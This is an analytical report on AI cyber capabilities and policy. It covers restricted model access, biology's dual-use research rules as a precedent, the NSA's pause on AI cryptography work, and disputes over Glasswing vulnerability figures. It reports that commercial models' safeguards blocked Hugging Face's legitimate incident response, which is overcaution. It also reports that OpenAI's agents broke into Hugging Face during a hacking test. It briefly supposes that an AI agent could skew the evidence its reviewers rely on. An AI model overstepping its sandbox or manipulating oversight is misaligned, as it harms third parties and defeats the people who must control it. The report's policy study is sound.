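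Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Its criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

Government involvement and the division between public and restricted models continued after the episode. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's next release again had two versions, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

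### The case for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks that restriction mostly hurts defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers already have downloadable models, which they can strip of safety training and train further for hacking. They are unlikely to rely on a company's closed model, where a team of specialists is watching for them.

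Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation, so better AI helps it little. AI that helps people write deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming crime. He would make the best hacking capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger downloadable models. He admits this would help some attackers, but he is more worried about the world's servers running on models China controls.

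The argument about skilled attackers is persuasive, but it applies much less to unskilled ones, who can't break into whichever organisation they choose and would gain the most from a capable model. Having many defenders also doesn't help if most of them are slow to use the tools, and Saxe himself says that what matters is who adopts the capability, how and how fast.

Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these capabilities is hopeless. Supporters of differential access can mostly agree, since they are trying to delay it. Nielsen, writing about technological bans in general, compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Whether restricting access is worthwhile also depends on how often it blocks legitimate users.

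Saxe and OpenAI both want defenders to use the capability widely and would monitor that use. They differ over whether a defender should have to apply for access first, and over downloadable models, which nobody can monitor after release.

### Who gets left out

A developer that can admit only a few organisations will naturally choose large and competent ones. Water utilities, schools and small hospitals are attractive targets with little money for security, and they tend to get access last. If attackers improve before then, these organisations can end up worse off than before, even while the average organisation becomes safer.

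Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for organisations that protect essential services. The training and help may matter as much as the access, because a small water utility that receives a list of forty flaws needs somebody who can fix them without interrupting the water supply.

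Other countries depend on American decisions as well as American companies. When Mythos 5 came back in June, organisations in the United States got it first. Swire argues that the US harms its own security if its allies can't use the best tools to protect their critical infrastructure. OpenAI has since given access to NATO's communications agency, though most countries are not in NATO. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

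Refusals can also exclude experts in the richest country. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting the attackers' commands and exploits, and safety controls on the commercial models they tried blocked the work. The team then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which did in hours what would usually take days. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Cory Ondrejka (2026) presents this as evidence that American defenders need better access. He is an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, and he discloses that it has a commercial interest in the rules.

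Ondrejka concedes that the controls exist because the danger is real, and that intruders steal credentials to get this kind of access. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response, but it aims to decide on applications within two days, so an organisation would be wise to apply before an attack.

### How long a head start lasts

Let *g* be the number of months by which downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Let *a* be the months a defender waits for access, and *r* the months it then needs to find its flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. It finishes with

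*g* − *a* − *r*

months to spare. If the result is negative, the flaws stay open for that long after attackers can download an equally good model.

A reasonable current estimate of *g* is five months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and in early November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks. This is a single comparison on three networks, and another test might give a different gap. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Moonshot got there slightly sooner, but it is only one company.

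Five months was the head start for the first defenders admitted. Others got less:

| Defenders | First use of a Mythos 5-class model | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Selected Glasswing partners | June 9 | About 5 months |
| Anthropic's enterprise customers, for scans only | August 21 | About 2½ months |
| Professionals approved under the three tiers | October 6 at the earliest | About 1 month |

If each group needs three months to find and fix its flaws, the Glasswing partners finish two months early, the enterprise customers about two weeks late, and the approved professionals two months late. Even the American partners lost two weeks to the June suspension, about a tenth of their head start. Some defenders did better than these figures suggest because they already had Mythos Preview or one of OpenAI's cyber models.

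Defenders with early access also get a new head start each time developers release a better model, before downloadable models catch up. A defender with immediate access to each new model can stay ahead as long as *r* is smaller than *g*. If *r* is larger, early access never fully solves the problem. A hospital that takes a year to update its equipment will be exposed for seven months after each advance, even if the manufacturer had the model on the first day.

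Defenders therefore gain from shortening *r* as well as from getting the capability early. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes an attempt to shorten *r* with agents that continuously find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for review. OpenAI defines the defenders' window as the gap between the defences in place and the widely available capability, so a model that a defender has but hasn't used doesn't widen it.

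For some attackers, the gap is shorter than five months. A thief who takes over an approved account gets the model immediately, and a state may have built its own. Once a patch is public, attackers may need only hours to write an exploit for the flaw it fixes. A customer who hasn't installed the patch by then has no head start, even if downloadable models are still far behind.

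## The view that biology's rules for dual-use research are a precedent

Governments that fund biology have mostly tried to control individual research projects, whereas differential access controls who may use a dangerous capability. They review risky projects before the work starts, attach conditions to grants, and sometimes ask scientists to leave details out of their papers. Some people think AI needs similar rules, with someone other than the researcher deciding whether hazardous work goes ahead.

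The United States has the longest record to learn from, having issued five policies on such research between 2012 and 2026.

### Seven kinds of experiment

The American rules go back to a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), proposed that scientists get a second opinion before doing any of seven kinds of experiment. Five of the seven outcomes that the government now refuses to fund have a close precursor on that list.

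| Experiments the Fink report wanted reviewed (2004) | Outcomes the government won't fund (2026) |
|---|---|
| Showing how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Making a pathogen resist useful drugs, or evade detection | Making it resist treatment or evade detection |
| Making a microbe more virulent | Increasing the harm it does |
| Making it more transmissible | Making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread |
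| Changing which species it infects | Changing which species or tissues it infects |
| Turning it into a weapon | No direct equivalent |
| No equivalent | Making a population more susceptible to it |
| No equivalent | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The committee wanted universities to use the safety boards they already had for genetic engineering, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise but not give orders.

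### The H5N1 papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could begin to spread more easily and what health agencies should watch for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had supported both projects.

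The board saw the papers only when they were on their way to publication. In December 2011 it advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers then agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In March 2012 the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had new information about the viruses and thought the revised papers would be less immediately useful to an attacker than they had feared. They had also found that the government had no workable way to share the details only with health officials in countries with outbreaks, who had a good claim to them. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

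Researchers had made the viruses, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts, before anyone objected. The obvious remedy was to review such work before it began.

### A list, a pause and a framework

The government issued its first policy on *dual-use research of concern* on the day the board's March meeting opened. It told agencies to check the projects they funded for work that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could have any of seven effects. A 2014 policy gave universities the same task. A list is easy to apply, but it covers only what its writers thought of. The list of agents left out the coronavirus that causes SARS.

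In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House paused new funding for *gain-of-function* research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Gain-of-function research is any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review framework. NIH would refer to the department any project it reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Department reviewers then asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Vaccine development and disease surveillance were exempt.

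By early 2023 only three projects had reached those reviewers. That could mean few scientists wanted to do such work, or that NIH was not referring the projects it should have. Readers can't tell which from the number alone, and the department didn't publish its deliberations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had never set a standard for what someone should "reasonably anticipate".

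Institutions also disagreed over whether researchers had to notify the government before an experiment. In 2022 Boston University scientists described experiments with an altered coronavirus. The university said that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that it did not have to notify the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases because the university had paid for the experiments itself. The institute's grants had supported related work in the laboratory, and an institute official said the institute should have heard about the plan first.

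Experts also disagreed about the size of the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured tighter rules, estimated in 2014 that a year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier answered that research like his would start one far less often than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so two honest reviewers weighing the same project's risks against its benefits could reach opposite decisions.

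In May 2024 the government combined its rules into one policy that covered a much longer list of agents. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than a year.

### Who decides now

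The replacement policy, dated July 20 (United States Government, 2026), drops the list of agents in favour of a two-part test. The government won't fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes *and* could have significant negative consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss to agriculture. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

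A project that only *might* have such an outcome can still get money, after four steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could meet the definition, and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it within the rules.
3. A single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation. It should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.
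4. The funding agency decides.

The plan in the second step has to prevent the dangerous outcome, so a university can't win approval by promising to take strict safety precautions while producing a more transmissible virus. If the work unexpectedly reaches a point where it may meet the definition, the scientist must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

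The first step is the weakest, because a scientist who wants a grant decides whether the project needs a review. The national body may audit up to 25% of the statements that no review is necessary. If it audits the full quarter at random, a laboratory that wrongly files three such statements has a 42% chance (0.75³) of avoiding an audit.

The test also leaves a lot to judgement. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires a review when there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it doesn't quantify either term. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's value for medical countermeasures against the harm it could do, but the policy doesn't explain how much value would change the decision.

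The rules were only partly in operation in December 2026. One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, and another gave them until mid-January. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and the review process is in place.

The policy largely does not cover privately funded work. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for privately funded projects of this kind and report them, but an organisation that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government says it would need a new law to go further. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a similar gap in DNA suppliers' checks on their orders and says Congress could close it.

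The rules also mostly exclude purely computational research, even if its purpose is to design a new biological agent. They apply once a project includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the administration chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

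### What the critics say

The strictest critics of the older rules wanted a ban and now have one, but microbiologists object that it is too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder to deal with future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spent money on safe laboratories and training.

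Lipsitch has argued for tighter rules for years, but in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, he says the policy's uncertain wording could make it too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall is harsher, saying in the same article that the policy is meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease.

The same account reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under the 2017 framework, the department's reviewers had received three projects in about five years. The figures measure different things, but they show how much the outcome depends on the definition and on who applies it, so anyone who proposes "the biology model" for AI needs to specify which version they mean.

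### Where AI research is different

A biologist can usually name the organism in a proposed experiment and predict roughly what might happen to it, but an AI developer who trains a large general model knows much less about what it will be able to do. A reviewer who read the training plans for Mythos Preview or the released Kimi K3.1 Pro would have found no hacking experiment to object to, though both models became good at hacking.

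The biology rules partly address this because they don't rely on prediction alone. A scientist also has to keep checking the work and stop if it becomes dangerous. An AI developer could likewise test a model during training and stop when it reaches a specified capability, and some developers' safety policies already work roughly this way. But a biologist can often discard one altered organism and keep the rest of the project, while a developer who finds a dangerous skill in a general model may be unable to remove it without damaging skills that customers want.

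A bigger obstacle is that biology's rules work mainly because universities need federal grants, whereas the leading AI companies fund their research with private capital. A government can still impose rules on them through contracts, new legislation or export controls, though export controls proved imprecise in the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Limits on publication also protect different things in biology and AI. A paper on a pathogen gives its reader knowledge, but turning that knowledge into a weapon still takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A model's weights are closer to a finished tool, since anyone with enough computing power can run them. Withholding weights is therefore more worthwhile than withholding most papers, and companies already have commercial reasons to do it. But if the weights are stolen or published even once, secrecy can't be restored.

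Biology's review process may also be too slow for AI. The national review body has 90 days to consider a biology project. If the leading companies are five months ahead of downloadable models, a 90-day review before each release would use up three-fifths of the time in which defenders could have a better model than attackers. Getting a signed statement for every experiment would be impractical when AI agents run thousands of them, as they did in the search for flaws in OpenBSD. Reviewers would have to approve whole programmes of work and then rely on monitoring.

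Finally, biology's rules are designed for human carelessness and misuse, and a virus can't influence the review of research on it. AI agents already do a good deal of AI research, and an agent with bad aims might help prepare the evidence that reviewers rely on. A review committee gives little protection against AI takeover unless it can check that evidence independently.

### Cryptography in December 2026

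A dispute over cryptography shows how some of this works in practice. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent.

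The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes for the US government and helps protect the government's communications. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say that all three companies paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

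On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted three days later says the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption, but the statement doesn't mention a pause.

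Withholding the details is easier here than it was with H5N1. Health agencies wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for, so the sensitive part of the papers was also the useful part. A bank that has been warned can switch to replacement encryption, which already exists, without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other researchers now know from the warning that there is a weakness to look for, but without a warning, few organisations would hurry to replace encryption that appeared to work.

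The pause is harder to defend. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

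The events partly support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could do the same. The replacement encryption also needs testing. On November 30 Anthropic published results about *lattices*, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption, including a quantum attack on some lattice schemes. Goldwasser says using the attack against today's systems would take astronomical resources. If American researchers stop looking, an adversary may find a more practical attack first.

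There is a reasonable case for the NSA's position, however. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work from companies that are responsible for their own security. China couldn't steal a discovery that nobody has made. A short pause could also give organisations time to change their encryption before anyone has a working attack.

The benefit shrinks as the pause gets longer. One of the sources in Geo News says the pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the delay already equals most of the lead the pause was supposed to protect. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans can't, and says there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sides with the government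 on who should decide. He calls encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it.

That interest is also a reason for concern, because the NSA exploits weaknesses in other people's encryption and may have a reason to want some of them kept quiet. Biology's review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased AI models as something like a secret regulatory regime. Under it, he says, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly, so outsiders can't tell what test those models failed.

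### Proposals to review AI research

The NSA is considering rules that go further than a temporary pause. The draft rules would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would let the agency see significant AI-backed findings in code-breaking first. The agency is also considering limits on how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The sources did not say whether the rules would be binding, and Reuters could not establish who would enforce them.

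A first look has a precedent in the 1980s, when the NSA ran a voluntary scheme in which cryptographers could send it their papers before publication. Clearances would be a much larger change, because the US government has rarely required them for theoretical science. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. One of the sources told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work after the government classified it.

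Other proposals concern AI research more generally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* takes up an earlier call by an international group of scientists that no AI should improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval. The paper points out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. Approving a single training run is a definite decision, but a person who approves a month of work by thousands of agents may understand very little of it. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid the problem by prohibiting some research on AI algorithms and chips outright, so that reviewers would not have to judge each project's benefits.

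A law California passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It doesn't require them to get approval for that use. As in the first step of the biology rules, the people doing the work make the first judgement. But California has no equivalent of the national body that can recommend against a biology project before it starts.

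Grant conditions have worked on a small scale. To receive money from a large AI grant programme at Stanford University, applicants had to describe how their project might harm society and how they would reduce the harm. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that 58% of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. The main AI companies don't need Stanford's money, so this is better evidence that researchers will tolerate review than that review could restrain a company.

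The analogy with biology is closest when an AI experiment has a specific and foreseeable hazard, as in the OpenAI hacking test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without predicting everything the models could do, a committee could have asked before the test began what they could reach if the isolation failed, who would notice, and how quickly someone could shut them down.

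## Does AI help cyber defenders more than attackers?

An AI that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. An attacker often needs only one unfixed flaw, so defenders have to fix any flaw an attacker might find. The offence-defence balance therefore depends partly on how thoroughly each side can search, and AI greatly reduces the work a thorough search takes.

### Why more searching may favour attackers first and defenders later

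In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides are investing little, and defenders when both are investing a lot. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain that this follows from two features of software. Attackers can use any flaw that defenders haven't found and fixed, and a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. If both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so attackers can use nearly all of theirs. If both search exhaustively, defenders will have fixed nearly every flaw that attackers find.

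Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. The probability that attackers find a given flaw and defenders miss it is *x*(1 − *x*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers find and defenders miss | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
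| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of flaws attackers can use rises until each side is finding half of all flaws, and then falls. But if one flaw is enough for a successful attack, defenders benefit only when they have found almost all of them.

The real situation differs from this model in ways that both help and hurt defenders. Two sides using the same AI will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But most programs keep changing, and Murphy and Stone note that new features, and even repairs, can introduce new flaws. AI coding assistants can add more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The number of flaws may therefore grow even as defenders fix them.

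### What a patch is worth

Suppose a defender finds a flaw and writes a patch. Let *H* be the harm if attackers exploited the flaw against every user, and *p* the probability that attackers would find it on their own. Without a patch, the expected harm is *pH*. If everyone installs the patch before an attack, it prevents all of that expected harm.

If only a few brilliant people could find a flaw, *p*, the chance that an attacker finds it, might be 2%, and fixing it achieves little. If attackers have the same AI as the defender, *p* might be 60%, making the same patch thirty times as valuable. A shared capability therefore makes defensive work more valuable, but only because it increases the threat.

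A published patch also shows attackers where to look. Suppose, pessimistically, that they always manage to exploit a flaw once its patch is public, and let *s* be the share of users who have installed the patch by then. The expected harm is now (1 − *s*)*H*, so publishing the patch reduces harm only if

*s* > 1 − *p*.

More than 98% of users have to install the patch in time when *p* is 2%, but just over 40% is enough when *p* is 60%. Keeping quiet about a flaw becomes less attractive over time because *p* rises as capable models spread.

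### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 22 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were both real and serious. The 90.6% figure applies only to flaws the model had rated as serious, so it is not evidence about the other 16,800 or so candidates.

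Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The company said that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. It had probably also missed some patches released without a public notice. But it admitted that slow patching was also a real problem. Maintainers already faced a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

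The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can use it later to check that the company hasn't changed the details, but it doesn't help them judge now how serious the flaw is.

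Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source work. Coopersmith (2026) copied the main figures in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with November's.

| Flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
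| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one nearly tripled. Not all of the 4,458 are dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, and some of those reports will be wrong. Candidates also queue before they are reported. Outside firms have reviewed only 6,376 of them, about 17%, and Anthropic says this human review limits the whole process.

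### The dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher account. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. It also reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

The figure of 217 fixes comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, while the dashboard's total is 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and concluded that VulnCheck had used the less favourable number. VulnCheck had already noticed the mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in those two months, rather than the ledger's 15. Neither count includes flaws that partners such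 as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products.

The ledger also contains about 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If Anthropic's definition applies, the duplicates are weak evidence about *p*. Over a fifth of the ledger's entries are flaws that Anthropic's models had reported more than once, which suggests that an attacker running a similar model would find many of the same ones.

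VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and asked whether such flaws are really useful to attackers. Attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within a few months, so about four would have been normal. The difference between two and four is too small to answer the question. The number would also be low if defenders were fixing the flaws in time.

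The criticism is stronger on the burden for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software uses. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed assessment. The share of valid reports is far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but that rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, so its results may not be typical. However, Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who can't rely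 on the severity ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

### Firms that repair their own code

Companies that own the code have fixed flaws much faster. When Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on version 150 of its Firefox browser, it discovered and repaired 271 flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth as many in version 148. Business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to assign repairs to their own staff, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers who also have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2,100 include flaws of any severity.

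The best evidence on firms comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Thomas Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from access. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of flaws made public each month in the products of the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about four a month to 32.

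The comparison with Chinese firms has obvious weaknesses because those firms are mostly smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the launch, and he found no effect when he tested a fake launch date a year earlier. When he used 26 large firms from other countries instead, the increase was only about 40%, though he had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

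Mosk also checked whether the firms with Mythos Preview had hit the bottleneck that slowed open-source repairs. He used flaws that an outside programme had reported to software makers, because it recorded the dates of both the report and the fix. The firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data include only flaws that were eventually fixed. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Some companies may therefore have long queues of unfixed flaws that outsiders can't see.

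He found no change in the number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure. The share exploited fell by about two thirds, but it would more than halve automatically if disclosures more than doubled while attacks stayed constant. The results support the more cautious conclusion that the firms published far more flaws without a visible increase in attacks. The data would not yet show any benefit from fixing flaws that attackers would have discovered next year.

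Other firms also benefited somewhat. Independent researchers, who are paid for finding flaws in companies' code, now had to compete with an AI at the Glasswing firms. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The researchers didn't have Mythos Preview, but some of their extra attention went to software the model had not yet reached.

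### What attackers gain

One of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks has 32 steps, from first exploring a company network to taking it over completely. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. By late May, Mythos Preview had also solved the institute's other simulation.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, whereas real attackers may have to avoid detection at every step. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed only 19% of the time. An attacker who needs only one flaw to get in would therefore probably still set off an alarm afterwards. That helps only if somebody responds, and an AI that completes the steps in minutes leaves less time to do so.

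*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a more even contest. In its competitions, AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own, and a defence counted as successful only if it kept intruders out and services running. There was no statistically significant difference between how often attackers got in and how often defenders succeeded. The experiment was small and could have missed a real difference, so the sides may not be equal, but the result counts against the claim that attackers must win whenever both sides have the same AI. Both sides in the competition had to act immediately, whereas many real organisations take months to install a patch.

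That delay is becoming more dangerous. By October 2025, the time available to deal with a newly disclosed flaw had already shrunk to days in some cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Mythos Preview later cut the time needed to produce a working exploit to hours. Yet Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

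Murphy and Stone call companies like these *trailing-edge organisations*. They run old software, have few security staff, and tend to spend more only after an attack. Putting off that spending has often been a reasonable gamble because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of earning $50,000, or $1,000 on average. A criminal whose time costs $3,000 will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $300, the attack becomes profitable.

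Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders eventually benefit when *both* sides invest more. The main gap in an optimistic reading of this argument is that trailing-edge organisations may not invest at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries whose defenders can't get the best models because of price, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

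Defenders who find and patch flaws one at a time may never reach the bottom rows of the table, where attackers have little left to find. *Formal verification* could get them there for some kinds of flaw. A programmer or an AI writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

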